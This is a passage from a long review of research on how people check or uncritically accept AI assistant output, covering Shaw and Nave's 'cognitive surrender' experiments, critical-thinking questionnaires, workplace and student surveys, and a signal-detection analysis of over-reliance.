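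Suppose a contract ends on 1 May 2027, cancelling it requires 90 days' notice, and the manager asks for the last day to cancel. The answer is 31 January. Counting 90 days as three months gives 1 February, which is a day late because February is short.

| Route | How someone reaches an answer | What an observer should see |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition | Thinks "three months" and answers 1 February | A quick answer without the assistant, often with the typical mistake |
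| Deliberation | Doubts the first guess and counts the days | A slower answer without the assistant, usually better, but worse under time pressure |
| Cognitive offloading | Asks the assistant to count the days and checks how it did so | Use of the assistant, with more rejections when it is wrong than when it is right |
| Cognitive surrender | Glances at the question and takes the assistant's date | Few rejections, short justifications, and high confidence even when the date is wrong |
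| Autopilot | Pastes in the question unread and sends on the reply | The same as surrender, except that the person may not know what the question was |

The theory also has mixed routes. A user might verify the assistant's date before adopting it, which should leave signs of checking. Another might accept the date first and think up reasons afterwards, giving a long justification without being any better at catching mistakes. Over months, a user's intuitions might also shift towards the answers the assistant usually gives, which would show up only in the user's guesses before consulting it.

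Shaw and Nave list the signs of surrender, and most of the other predictions follow from how they describe the routes. Several routes are hard to tell apart. If the assistant correctly answers 31 January, people who check it and people who surrender will submit the same date. Shaw and Nave therefore classified only the cases in which someone consulted the AI and it was wrong. They counted a case as surrender if the person followed the wrong answer, and as offloading if the person rejected it and answered correctly.

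This scoring rule does not measure the process the definition describes. Someone who counts the days, miscounts and agrees with the assistant's wrong date has deliberated, but the rule counts this as surrender. It also counts it as surrender when someone had already settled on 1 February before asking. This matters because the wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments were the ones people tend to reach by intuition.

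### Does "System 3" explain more than automation bias?

Shaw and Nave say that automation bias refers to specific errors, whereas surrender is a "broader disposition of epistemic dependence" in which people stop deliberating. In their experiments, people who used the AI did better than those without it when it was right and worse when it was wrong. Surrender covers more in one respect, because it can account for both results, while automation bias refers only to the harmful one.

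But psychologists already explained automation bias mainly by where people direct their attention, and someone who isn't paying attention will accept right answers as readily as wrong ones. The older idea also covers omissions, which Tri-System Theory handles poorly because Shaw and Nave's routes all begin with a question or some other stimulus. If the summary leaves out an automatic renewal, Daniel has no wrong answer to adopt and never learns that there was a question to ask.

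System 3 also fits oddly with Systems 1 and 2, because those are ways a person thinks and System 3 is a source of answers. Daniel could forward a colleague's summary without reading it, and his own thinking would be the same. To show that the artificial source matters, researchers would need to give people identical answers and vary whether they came from a machine or a person. Shaw and Nave instead compared people using AI with people working alone.

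Shaw and Nave did consider a simpler explanation, that people follow a System 1 rule of thumb such as "the assistant is usually right". Feedback should weaken such a rule once people see the assistant make mistakes. When Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them after each question whether they had been right, they rejected wrong AI answers about twice as often, but still followed most of them. Shaw and Nave interpret the fact that people kept following wrong answers as a sign of surrender. But the rule-of-thumb explanation predicts the improvement, and a handful of questions may be too few to unlearn a rule that works well elsewhere. So far, "System 3" helps researchers describe how people use AI answers, but adds little to explaining why people don't check them.

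### Beliefs that arrive with the help

Guingrich and colleagues describe a case that the other accounts tend to miss. Someone asks a chatbot how to raise a problem with their partner. The chatbot helps with the wording and also remarks that the partner's behaviour was inconsiderate. The user comes to believe that the partner doesn't respect them, starts an argument, and makes later decisions about the relationship with that belief in mind. The user delegated only the wording, and may have edited it carefully, but also came away with a new belief about the partner.

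They call this belief offloading when the person adopts the belief at least partly because of the AI's output, acts or reasons on it, and keeps doing so over time. They contrast it with delegation, where someone asks the AI for research but keeps the final say over what to believe.

Suppose Ruth's summary describes the supplier's liability cap as "standard for the industry". She checks the amount against the contract and finds it correct, but she can't learn from the contract whether it is standard. If she accepts the phrase, doesn't negotiate the cap, and uses the same figure as her benchmark next year, she meets all three conditions. A researcher who checked only whether she had compared the summary with the contract would see nothing wrong. The pattern resembles Langer's premature cognitive commitment.

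The boundaries of belief offloading are still vague. Guingrich and colleagues first require all three conditions, then allow that the first two may be enough. They say it differs from learning something from another person because the AI generates or frames a claim that the user would not have reached alone, but a good lawyer also does this for clients. Their definition leaves out whether the user had good reason to trust the source. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often such beliefs take hold.

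### Trait, state or policy

Engagement could be a trait, a lasting feature of a person. Shaw and Nave found that people who scored higher on need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking, were less affected by whether the AI was right. Salomon also allowed that personality could play a part. But a trait cannot explain why the same manager reads one application properly and glances at the next, or why the children tried harder when told to learn, since their personalities had not changed. Shaw and Nave call surrender a state in one place and a disposition in another, but their routes describe what someone does with one question, which makes surrender a state.

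A policy is a rule for deciding when to pay attention. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) recommend such rules in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*. For example, before asking an AI about anything consequential, users should decide whether it is acting as a tool, an adviser or a brainstorming partner. They should check its answers against independent sources more carefully when the stakes are higher, and wait before acting on a high-stakes decision. Someone can set such a rule thoughtfully and then follow it without much thought. Calling this a mindful policy is clearer than saying the person was mindful every time they applied it.

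The accounts also differ over effort. Salomon built it into his definition, and Shaw and Nave associate offloading with slow, deliberate thought. But a contracts lawyer might notice a wrong renewal date at a glance, using less effort than Ruth and catching more, and would still look less engaged by Salomon's measure. Effort doesn't guarantee independence either. Guingrich and colleagues think people can offload a belief even during a long exchange in which they question and refine what the AI tells them. The field usually treats effort as part of mindful engagement, but measuring it is a poor substitute for knowing what the person was attending to.

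The accounts also disagree about learning. As an educational psychologist, Salomon saw learning as the main purpose of engagement, but Shaw and Nave's offloading requires only that people reason while they use the tool. The concern with belief offloading is what stays with the user afterwards, which reverses Salomon's standard. Under Perkins's sensible compromise, Ruth doesn't have to learn anything from this contract, but she must already know enough about contracts to judge the summary.

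### Three ways to handle the contract

The table applies these accounts to Ruth and to both versions of Daniel, assuming that the summary is accurate.

| Account | Ruth checks the clauses | Daniel never thinks of reading the page | Daniel decides the page isn't worth reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salomon on effort | Engaged | Not engaged | Not engaged with this contract |
| Salomon and colleagues on effects with and of | Good page, and she may keep some of the knowledge | Good page, nothing kept | Good page, nothing kept |
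| Perkins on handing over decisions | Keeps the judgement herself | Hands it over without noticing | Hands it over sensibly, if he knows when to take it back |
| Shaw and Nave on routes | Verifies, then adopts | Autopilot | Autopilot, though it may be a good choice |
| Guingrich and colleagues on beliefs | Keeps the final say | Forms no belief about the terms | Forms no belief about the terms |
| Lopez-Lopez and colleagues on rules | Checks before acting | Has no rule | Has a rule, but should make some check |

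The accounts differ most over the case where Daniel decides not to read the page. Salomon's measure cannot distinguish this from the case where he never thought about reading it, because he puts no effort into the page either way. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system may be the best choice, but the routes they describe begin when the contract arrives, so they don't cover a decision Daniel made months earlier. The accounts from Perkins and from Lopez-Lopez and colleagues can take that decision into account, but only if the person applying them knows about it.

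Neither Daniel fits the definition of cognitive surrender very well. Surrendering means adopting the AI's answer as one's own, and Daniel doesn't know what the answer is. If the manager phoned to ask about the notice period, Daniel would have to open the page and look.

If the supplier had changed the notice period in a side letter that nobody uploaded, Salomon would still count Ruth as engaged, because she put in the same effort. But the summary would be wrong and she would have followed it, so she would now count as having surrendered under the rule Shaw and Nave used in their experiments, even though she compared every important clause with the contract.

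## Can people report how critically they use AI?

Shaw and Nave's scoring rule can miss that Ruth compared the clauses, but a researcher could find out by asking her. Asking also takes little effort, and it works for tasks that nobody can score. However, Daniel may not know that he used the AI mindlessly, or may not want to say so.

### How a questionnaire becomes a measure

Researchers can ask people to rate their agreement with statements such as "I check what AI tells me" from 1 to 5. To use these ratings as a measure, they have to show that answers to the different statements correlate, that the answers are stable over time, and that they are related to something besides other questionnaire answers. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* reports six studies with 1,341 people that tested the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale on all three points.

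The researchers began with 90 statements adapted from three older questionnaires about critical thinking. For example, a statement about checking a source's credibility before making a judgement became one about checking the sources of AI-generated information before relying on it. Three of the researchers cut the list to 30. Over four rounds, 24 students and recent graduates then sorted the statements into five intended categories: verification, motivation, reflection, scepticism and openness. A statement passed if at least 72% of these judges chose the right category and it led the most popular wrong category by at least 51 percentage points. After rewording some statements and deleting others, the researchers had 27 left.

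The next step was factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements whose answers rise and fall together. Suppose people who say they check AI's sources also tend to say they consult other opinions, but neither answer helps to predict whether they worry about AI's effect on the environment. The first two answers probably have something in common that the third lacks. Researchers call this a factor, and treat each answer as a mixture:

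answer = loading × factor + everything else

When 270 American adults rated the 27 statements, the researchers found three factors: verifying AI content, being motivated to understand how AI works, and reflecting on its wider consequences. They removed statements whose answers followed no factor closely, followed two at once, or were grouped with the wrong factor, leaving 13. Two later samples, of 376 and 290 people, gave the same three factors.

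Factor analysis shows which statements people answer in similar ways, but not which statements matter to the concept being measured. The discarded statements included one about staying sceptical of AI information until sure it is accurate, and one about looking at things in more than one way before agreeing with the AI. Those two come closest to measuring readiness to depart from the AI's answer, which is essential to mindful engagement. None of the 13 remaining statements is about changing or rejecting the AI's answer.

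Reliability has two common meanings. One is internal consistency, usually expressed as Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form, with k statements and an average correlation of r between them:

alpha = (k × r) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The five verification statements had an alpha of 0.89, which implies an average correlation of about 0.62. That is high partly because the statements are close to paraphrases of one another. One is about trying to check whether AI content is reliable, and another is about often checking that it is correct and clear. If Daniel overrates his own habits, he will rate himself highly on all five, and the alpha will still be high.

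The other meaning is stability over time. Among 92 people in Singapore who answered again after a week, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.70, and among 122 who waited two weeks, they correlated at 0.65. So people kept roughly the same rank, though with a good deal of movement. Even a perfectly stable score would describe Daniel's general tendency, not what he did with one contract.

The overall score is the average of the three parts, so someone who rarely checks AI output can outscore someone who always does. A person who hardly ever checks (1 out of 5) but is fascinated by how AI works (5) and often thinks about its ethics (5) scores 3.7. Ruth, who always checks (5) but has little interest in the other two subjects (2 and 2), scores 3.0. A researcher who wants to know who checks contract summaries would do better to use the verification part alone.

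### Does the score predict anything?

Researchers usually first compare a new scale with other questionnaires. This one correlated most strongly with a measure of general critical thinking disposition (0.70), but the researchers had adapted their statements from that measure and two others. Its correlation with need for cognition was 0.36. It had almost no correlation (0.01) with a social desirability scale, which identifies people who claim implausible virtues, such as always being a good listener. This is some evidence that respondents weren't boasting, but they could still be honestly mistaken about their own habits.

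In the first comparison with performance, self-reported critical thinking did not predict better scores. The researchers gave 376 people four trick questions, such as how much dirt is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. (There is none, because it is a hole.) They expected people who reported more critical thinking to do better, but these people tended to do slightly worse, by an amount within the range of chance. The researchers later suggested that many participants already knew such questions. Some may have, but only 35% answered the one about the hole correctly.

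They then designed a task closer to everyday use. A chatbot presented 191 adults with 12 statements, half of them true, and the participants marked each one correct, incorrect or unsure. Six statements came with a working link to a relevant page. For the other six, the link was broken, irrelevant or missing. Afterwards, participants reported how much they had checked and how. They also wrote for five minutes about the use of AI and rated the depth of their own reflections, and a language model rated the reflections too.

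| What the researchers compared with the overall score | How they recorded it | Variation the score explained |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of checking | Participants' own report | 2% |
| Variety of checking methods | Participants' own report | 3% |
| Accuracy on all 12 statements | Answers marked right or wrong | 6% |
| Accuracy with a relevant link | Answers marked right or wrong | 1%, within chance |
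| Accuracy without a relevant link | Answers marked right or wrong | 8% |
| Depth of reflection | Participants' own rating | 9% |
| Depth of reflection | Language model's rating of the text | 3% |

The 6% for accuracy is the most important result because it links the questionnaire to something other than self-report. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25. One extra point on the five-point scale went with about 0.8 more correct answers out of 12. This relationship is strong enough for comparing large groups, but far too weak for an employer to predict from Daniel's score whether he will catch a wrong renewal date.

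It is also unclear whether checking produced the better answers. "Unsure" always counted as wrong, so on the six statements without useful links, guessing would get three right on average, while admitting uncertainty each time would get none. High scorers were less likely to choose "unsure" on these statements. The scale's developers think they looked for evidence elsewhere, but willingness to guess or better general knowledge would also raise their accuracy. The closest equivalent in the experiment to Ruth opening the contract was following a working link. The overall score did not reliably predict this, but the score on the verification part did, explaining 3% of the variation.

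### Other scales

Jason Thatcher and colleagues published a measure of mindfulness in information technology use in 2018, before chatbots such as ChatGPT existed. Its four dimensions, drawn from Langer's psychology, are noticing distinctions, being aware of several perspectives, being open to novelty, and attending to the present. High scorers pay attention to what a program can do and look for new ways to use it. Thatcher and colleagues related the scores to how actively people used software, such as whether they tried to innovate with it. But an adventurous user may not be careful. Daniel could find a dozen clever uses for the office assistant and still forward its contract summaries unread.

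The Generative AI Engagement Scale, which its developers tested on 414 people, has the same limitation. One part measures how often people use AI for their own interests and for tasks. The other measures how questioning, expressive and precise they are when they interact with it. The developers found that established predictors of technology adoption had different relationships with the two kinds of use, and that users fell into four groups. These findings are useful for understanding adoption, but they don't show whether someone who asks a chatbot many precise questions ever doubts the replies.

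Fischer and Schraffenberger propose a scale in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?* for people, such as doctors, who make decisions with the help of a recommendation system. They argue that the usual method, comparing decisions before and after the recommendation, reveals little about the thinking in between. Their scale might measure understanding, confidence, evaluating information, comparing alternatives and reflection. They have collected candidate statements for the scale but have not yet tested them on anyone.

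Their draft has a wording problem that affects the whole field. Many of the statements are about whether the system helped the user do something, such as explore other solutions. Fischer and Schraffenberger prefer this to asking whether the user did it, because they want to improve the systems. But Ruth checked the assistant's summary without its help, so she would have to disagree that it helped her do so. Confidence is also an awkward dimension, as the researchers acknowledge, because an overconfident person may feel no need to examine anything.

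### What office workers report

The best-known survey on the subject, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), covers particular tasks rather than general habits. Its 319 participants used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each described three times they had used it, ideally once to create something, once to find information and once to get advice. This produced 936 usable examples.

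For each example, participants said whether they had done any critical thinking, and why or why not. They also rated, on a five-point scale, their confidence in their own ability to do the task without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. Then they rated whether six kinds of mental activity, from recalling facts to evaluating ideas, took more or less effort with AI.

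Participants reported critical thinking in 555 examples, or 59%. Each extra point of confidence in the AI halved the odds of reporting it, so a 60% chance would fall to about 43%. The odds rose by about 30% with each extra point of confidence in their own ability, and by about 36% with each extra point of confidence in evaluating the output. (These figures are calculated from the published coefficients of −0.69, 0.26 and 0.31.) General trust in AI made no detectable difference once the model included confidence in the particular task.

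Confidence in AI may make people think less critically, but Lee and colleagues say that their analysis does not establish causation, and at least two other explanations fit the same result. The task could affect both how confident people are and how hard they think. Someone who asks for a spelling check has good reason to be confident in the AI and little reason to think hard about its corrections. Thinking critically about the AI's output could also lower people's confidence in it. One lawyer in the survey had checked the laws that ChatGPT found for him and noticed that it tended to make things up. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give people the same task and randomly vary what they are led to believe about the assistant's record.

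Participants also meant quite different things by "yes". Some counted comparing the output with outside sources (114 people), and others counted adjusting its style (45) or working on the prompt (30). Daniel could therefore report critical thinking because he had made an email sound more like himself. Participants reported less effort in most examples, from 55% for evaluation to 79% for comprehension. These answers are also hard to interpret, because Lee and colleagues noticed that some participants had confused putting less effort into the task with putting less effort into thinking critically.

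### What students report

*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. The students rated their trust in AI, how routinely they used it, and three habits in their coursework: reflection, the need to understand things, and critical thinking. Students who trusted AI more used it more routinely. Those whose routine use was one standard deviation higher scored 0.66 standard deviations lower on reflection, 0.41 lower on critical thinking and 0.21 lower on the need to understand.

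The paper describes these as effects of AI use, and suggests a cycle in which use weakens students' habits and weaker habits lead to more use. But the students answered everything in one survey, so the direction of cause and effect in the model comes from theory. Students who never liked working through proofs may have been the first to use a chatbot for them. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that they found associations, not causes. Testing whether habits decline would require following the same students from before they became heavy users.

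Their result also seems to conflict with one from the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale, on which more frequent users scored higher (a correlation of 0.26). Both could be right, because the students were describing their coursework in general, while the other participants were describing what they do with AI output. The word "often" may also mislead. Someone who consults a chatbot fifty times a week and checks ten of the answers can truthfully say she often checks, while someone who consults it twice and checks both answers might hesitate to say so.

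### Are mindful people better at using AI advice?

Psychologists also use questionnaires to measure mindfulness in the meditative sense, as a personality trait. If that trait made people more careful with AI, employers could look for it when hiring or try to train it. In *Mindfulness, creative self-efficacy, and communal-agentic orientation in human–AI decision-making*, Xavier, Hughes and Korunka (2026) had 549 UK professionals decide on a budget allocation, see input from an AI, and decide again. The researchers expected more mindful people to be more likely to revise their decision.

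Mindfulness on its own had no detectable relationship with revising, which 28% of participants did. But the researchers found that the relationship depended on creative self-efficacy, which is people's belief in their ability to come up with creative ideas (p = 0.034). More mindful people tended to revise more if their creative self-efficacy was low and less if it was high. Neither tendency was statistically significant within its own group, though, and the interaction was one of several the researchers tested.

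The published figures also need correcting. According to the text, more people lowered their allocation than raised it, but a table shows the reverse. The main analysis is described as predicting only whether people changed their answer, but its reported deviance (a measure of how badly a model fits) is 862. Since 156 people revised their answer and 393 did not, even a model with no predictors would have a deviance of about 655. A value of 862 would be plausible for a model with three outcomes (up, down and no change), so it is unclear which analysis produced the results.

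Even with perfect figures, the study could not show that mindful people use advice better. Xavier and colleagues note that they counted any revision, whether or not it moved towards the AI's recommendation or improved the decision. A manager who studied the advice and kept her budget for good reason counts the same as one who ignored it.

### Would Daniel know?

All of this research depends on people knowing what they did with the AI's output. Someone who overlooks a renewal clause doesn't notice doing so and can't report it. If mindless use goes unnoticed in this way, the most mindless users will give the least accurate answers.

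In the survey of office workers, participants said they had not thought critically in about two-fifths of their examples, so the objection is too strong as a general rule. One had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound more professional and knew it could do so, "so I just never thought about it". People can apparently recognise afterwards that they weren't thinking critically, at least when someone asks about a particular occasion and has explained what critical thinking might look like. The survey can't show how often participants were mistaken in the 555 examples where they said they had thought critically, because nobody examined the work.

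To find out whether people can report how critically they use AI, researchers need to compare people's impressions with measurements. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for task time in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*. They wrote 24 short tasks, such as naming Olympic medallists or summarising an article. One group of 401 people predicted how long the tasks would take with and without AI help. Another 836 people did the tasks, either alone or with a chatbot, while a hidden timer ran.

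The predicted times for working alone were accurate on average, but tasks done with AI took almost a minute longer than predicted. People expected AI to save 68 seconds per task. It saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks, but overall there was no significant difference in time between those who used it and those who didn't. Those who used AI still rated their effort 0.6 points lower on a seven-point scale.

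The speedup illusion is an error in forecasting rather than memory, because the people who made the predictions had not done the tasks. It doesn't show that Daniel would misreport what he did this morning. The effort result is more relevant. Work with AI felt easier but was no faster, so a user's report that a task took little effort doesn't show that she spent little time on it. Ruth might spend ten minutes comparing clauses and find it easy because the summary showed her where to look. Yu and colleagues suspect that people expect AI to save time because it saves effort. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

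The reflection exercise from the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale allows a more direct comparison, because participants and a language model both rated a text the participants had just written. Participants' questionnaire scores explained 9% of the variation in their own ratings but only 3% of the variation in the model's. People who think of themselves as reflective may rate anything they write generously. The model's rough five-level rating could also have missed real differences. On the fact-checking task, however, the scores predicted accuracy better than they predicted reported checking. So people do not always overrate themselves in self-reports, and researchers cannot correct for the error by subtracting a fixed amount. They also cannot rely on how sure people feel, since users can be confident in a wrong answer they took from an AI.

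Questionnaires are much better for finding out why people don't check. In the survey of office workers, 44 people said they lacked time, 58 had trouble inspecting the output, often because they didn't know the subject, and 11 said checking was not their job. To an observer, they might all look like Daniel. But extra time won't help someone who cannot judge a translation, and a language course won't help a salesman who has to meet a daily quota. Brain recordings need special equipment and still would not reveal these reasons.

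Self-report is also the most direct way to learn whether Daniel decided not to read the summary or never considered it. "Did you open the contract?" is easier to answer truthfully than "Do you use AI critically?", because it asks about an act he can remember and someone else could verify. The best time to ask is the same day and before he learns whether the summary was right, since he might otherwise invent a policy to explain a lucky guess.

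If Daniel's employer asks him the question after every contract, though, he will probably start opening the contracts. Fischer and Schraffenberger would count that as a benefit, because they hope that a scale could also serve as a reminder to evaluate what the system recommends. But it would bias a researcher's measurement of how often Daniel opens contracts when nobody is going to ask.

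## What do deliberately planted errors reveal?

Daniel's employer could test whether he reads the summaries instead of asking him. A colleague could change the notice period in one of them from 90 days to 60 and see whether he forwards it. Airport security services run a similar test by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. Researchers have also planted errors in AI answers, and people often accept them. The reason is harder to determine, because someone may miss an error through inattention, lack of knowledge or reasonable trust in the tool.

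### Why plant errors?

Good AI tools make too few mistakes for researchers to study easily how well people catch them. Suppose researchers want to estimate the share of errors that users catch, to within 10 percentage points and with the usual 95% confidence:

errors needed = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 96

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, the 0.1 is the 10-point margin, and 0.5 × 0.5 covers the least predictable case, in which users catch half of the errors. If the tool errs on 1% of tasks, producing 96 errors will take about 9,600 tasks, and someone will have to check them all to find the errors. If researchers plant an error in every second task, they need only 192 tasks and already know where the errors are.

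Planting errors also allows a fairer comparison. Real errors tend to occur on difficult tasks, where users are also likely to make mistakes, so a low catch rate might just mean that the tasks were hard. By planting errors, researchers can give some people a right answer and others a wrong answer to the same question.

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave planted errors in the three experiments behind their idea of cognitive surrender. In total, 1,372 participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. If it cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

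Most participants could consult an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Shaw explains that they could chat with it about anything. If they asked about the puzzle in front of them, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. Participants did not know about these instructions and were free to ignore the assistant.

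In Study 1, held in a university laboratory, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the assistant. Study 3 tested online whether money and feedback would make people more careful. The table shows how many puzzles people solved in each.

| | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 3, no payment for right answers and no feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
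| Study 3, payment for right answers and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

People in Study 1 consulted the assistant on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. In the Capitol Forum call, Nave said anyone would expect good advice to help, and the key finding was that bad advice left people worse off than no advice. However, averaging accuracy across the assistant's right and wrong answers gives about 51%, which is higher than the 45.8% people managed alone.

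The assistant also raised people's average confidence, from 65.3% among those who worked alone to 77.0% among those who had it. Only part of this nearly 12-point increase was justified, because average accuracy rose by about 5 points. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the assistant were not reliably less confident than the others, which suggests that many of them didn't notice the errors. In Study 3, where people rated their confidence after every puzzle, they were about as confident when the assistant was wrong as when it was right.

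Study 2 added time pressure by giving 228 of its 485 participants only 30 seconds for each puzzle, while the rest had no limit. Everyone had the assistant on all but one randomly chosen puzzle. On that puzzle, accuracy was 46.9% without the time limit and 32.6% with it. Under time pressure, people who used the assistant at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right, more than people solved alone with no limit. They solved 12.1% when it was wrong.

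It is less clear whether time pressure made people follow more wrong answers. The reported rates are nearly the same, at 74.6% without the time limit and 72.3% with it. But a later analysis in the same paper, pooling all three studies, implies a rate of about 80% under time pressure. The two analyses may differ in how they treated people who ran out of time.

In Study 3, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They overrode 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw, while the other participants overrode 20.0%. They also overrode fewer right answers (7.8% compared with 12.4%), so they had not simply become more suspicious of every answer.

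Payment and feedback made participants override more wrong answers, but the study gives no sign that this reduced the loss of accuracy when the AI was wrong. Participants who received payment and feedback solved 64.2% of the puzzles without AI and 45.5% when it was wrong, a fall of 18.7 points. Accuracy fell by 11.7 points among the other participants. The difference between the two falls could be due to chance, because each participant attempted only one puzzle without AI. Participants who received payment and feedback also had more right answers to lose, because they were trying harder.

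### Who followed the wrong answers?

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. In Study 1, each standard deviation increase in trust was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. But Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles. Someone who had just taken five answers from the assistant, without learning that some were wrong, might have reported more trust as a result.

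People who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong answers, perhaps because they were more inclined to check or found the puzzles easier. Those who scored higher on need for cognition used the assistant less in Study 1, but once they had consulted it, they were not reliably less likely to follow it in either Study 1 or Study 2. When Shaw and Nave pooled all three studies, however, an increase of one standard deviation in need for cognition was associated with roughly half the odds of following a wrong answer instead of overriding it and getting the puzzle right.

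### How many mistakes did the assistant cause?

In Study 1, accuracy was 14.3 percentage points lower when the assistant was wrong than when people had no assistant. That figure understates the effect of seeing a wrong answer, because it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat. They opened it on 52.8 of every 100 puzzles where it would have been wrong. If the assistant made no difference on the other 47.2, all 14.3 extra mistakes must have come from the puzzles on which people consulted it:

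14.3 ÷ 0.528 ≈ 27

For every 100 wrong answers people saw from the assistant, they made about 27 more mistakes than they would have made alone. They followed about 80 of the 100, so they would probably have made roughly 53 of those mistakes anyway. This is plausible because the planted errors were the answers that people tend to think of first. Someone who already believed that the ball cost 10 cents would have seen the assistant agree.

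The estimate of 27 depends on the assumption that the assistant had no effect when people didn't consult it. Its presence might have made them lazier on every puzzle, in which case 27 is too high. In Study 2, people who used the assistant at most once did about as well as people without it, which somewhat supports the assumption. But these people had chosen to work alone and may have been better at puzzles to begin with.

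### Could people tell right answers from wrong ones?

People might often follow wrong answers because they can't tell them from right ones, or because they override the assistant only when they are very suspicious. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (sensitivity) from the general tendency to accept or reject answers (bias).

To apply the theory, researchers need to know how often people override both wrong answers (the hit rate) and right answers (the false-alarm rate). In Study 1, the hit rate was 20.2% and the false-alarm rate was 7.3%.

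The theory supposes that every answer arouses some degree of suspicion, and that people override an answer when their suspicion passes a threshold. Levels of suspicion follow a bell curve for right answers and another of the same width for wrong answers, shifted towards greater suspicion if people have any ability to tell the two apart. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations.

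Only 7.3% of right answers were suspicious enough to override. On a bell curve, the top 7.3% begins 1.45 standard deviations above the centre, so the threshold was 1.45 above the centre for right answers. The top 20.2% begins 0.83 above the centre, so the same threshold was 0.83 above the centre for wrong answers. The two centres must therefore be 0.62 apart:

sensitivity = 1.45 − 0.83 = 0.62

A sensitivity of 0 means that people can't tell right from wrong answers at all. At 0.62, someone with no leaning either way would override 62% of wrong answers and 38% of right ones. People in Study 1 overrode far fewer of both, so they leaned strongly towards accepting. Bias is the distance from the neutral threshold, which lies halfway between the two centres, to the threshold people actually used:

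bias = (1.45 + 0.83) ÷ 2 = 1.14

A positive figure here means a leaning towards accepting. The same calculation for the other published rates gives these results:

| | Wrong answers overridden | Right answers overridden | Sensitivity | Bias towards accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0.62 | 1.14 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.31 | 1.00 |
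| Study 3, payment and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.22 | 0.81 |

People could barely tell the assistant's right answers from its wrong ones without payment and feedback. When they received both, their sensitivity to the difference was about four times as high, while their bias fell only slightly. Since the puzzles were the same, this is good evidence that people could have done better in the other conditions.

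The calculation treats everyone as one average person, though, who may not resemble anybody in the group. Suppose one person in five is like Ruth and catches every wrong answer, while the other four are like Daniel and accept everything. The group would override 20% of wrong answers, much as in Study 1, but nobody in it would be slightly suspicious. To distinguish this group from one in which everyone is slightly suspicious, researchers need many answers from each person, and in Study 1 people saw only about two wrong answers each.

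A bias towards accepting isn't necessarily a fault either. Someone who expects a tool to be right nearly all the time should need a strong reason to override it, and nobody had told the participants that this one would be wrong half the time.

### Recording the first answer

Shaw and Nave could not tell which participants already had the wrong answer in mind before consulting the assistant. Many researchers avoid this problem by collecting people's own answers before showing them the AI's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 used this kind of design.

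Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios for such designs in 2023. Relative AI reliance measures how often people accept help they need, and relative self-reliance measures how often they resist being misled. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions, which in words are:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the person corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

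relative self-reliance = right first answers that the person kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

Suppose someone answers 100 questions about contracts, each with two options, before and after seeing the AI's answer. These counts are invented:

| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 6 |
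| Right | Wrong | 8 | 12 |
| Right | Right | 35 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | 14 |

Relative AI reliance is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.8, and relative self-reliance is 8 ÷ 20, or 0.4. This person usually accepts good advice but gives up most of their own right answers when the AI contradicts them. A perfect user would score 1 on both ratios. Researchers need to report them together, because someone who always adopts the AI's answer scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and someone who never changes an answer scores the reverse.

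The ratios leave out the last two rows, where the person and the AI agreed from the start. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) explains that such cases do not clearly show reliance. A simpler measure, the share of wrong advice that people end up accepting, would include them and count 26 failures out of 35. But in 14 of those failures, the person already agreed with the AI, so its advice did not change their answer.

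In Study 1, people got at most 20 puzzles right for every 100 wrong answers they saw from the assistant, and the earlier estimate suggests that they would have got about 27 more right alone. These rough figures imply a relative self-reliance of no more than about 0.43. So even after setting aside the mistakes they would have made anyway, people seem to have given up more right answers because of the assistant than they kept.

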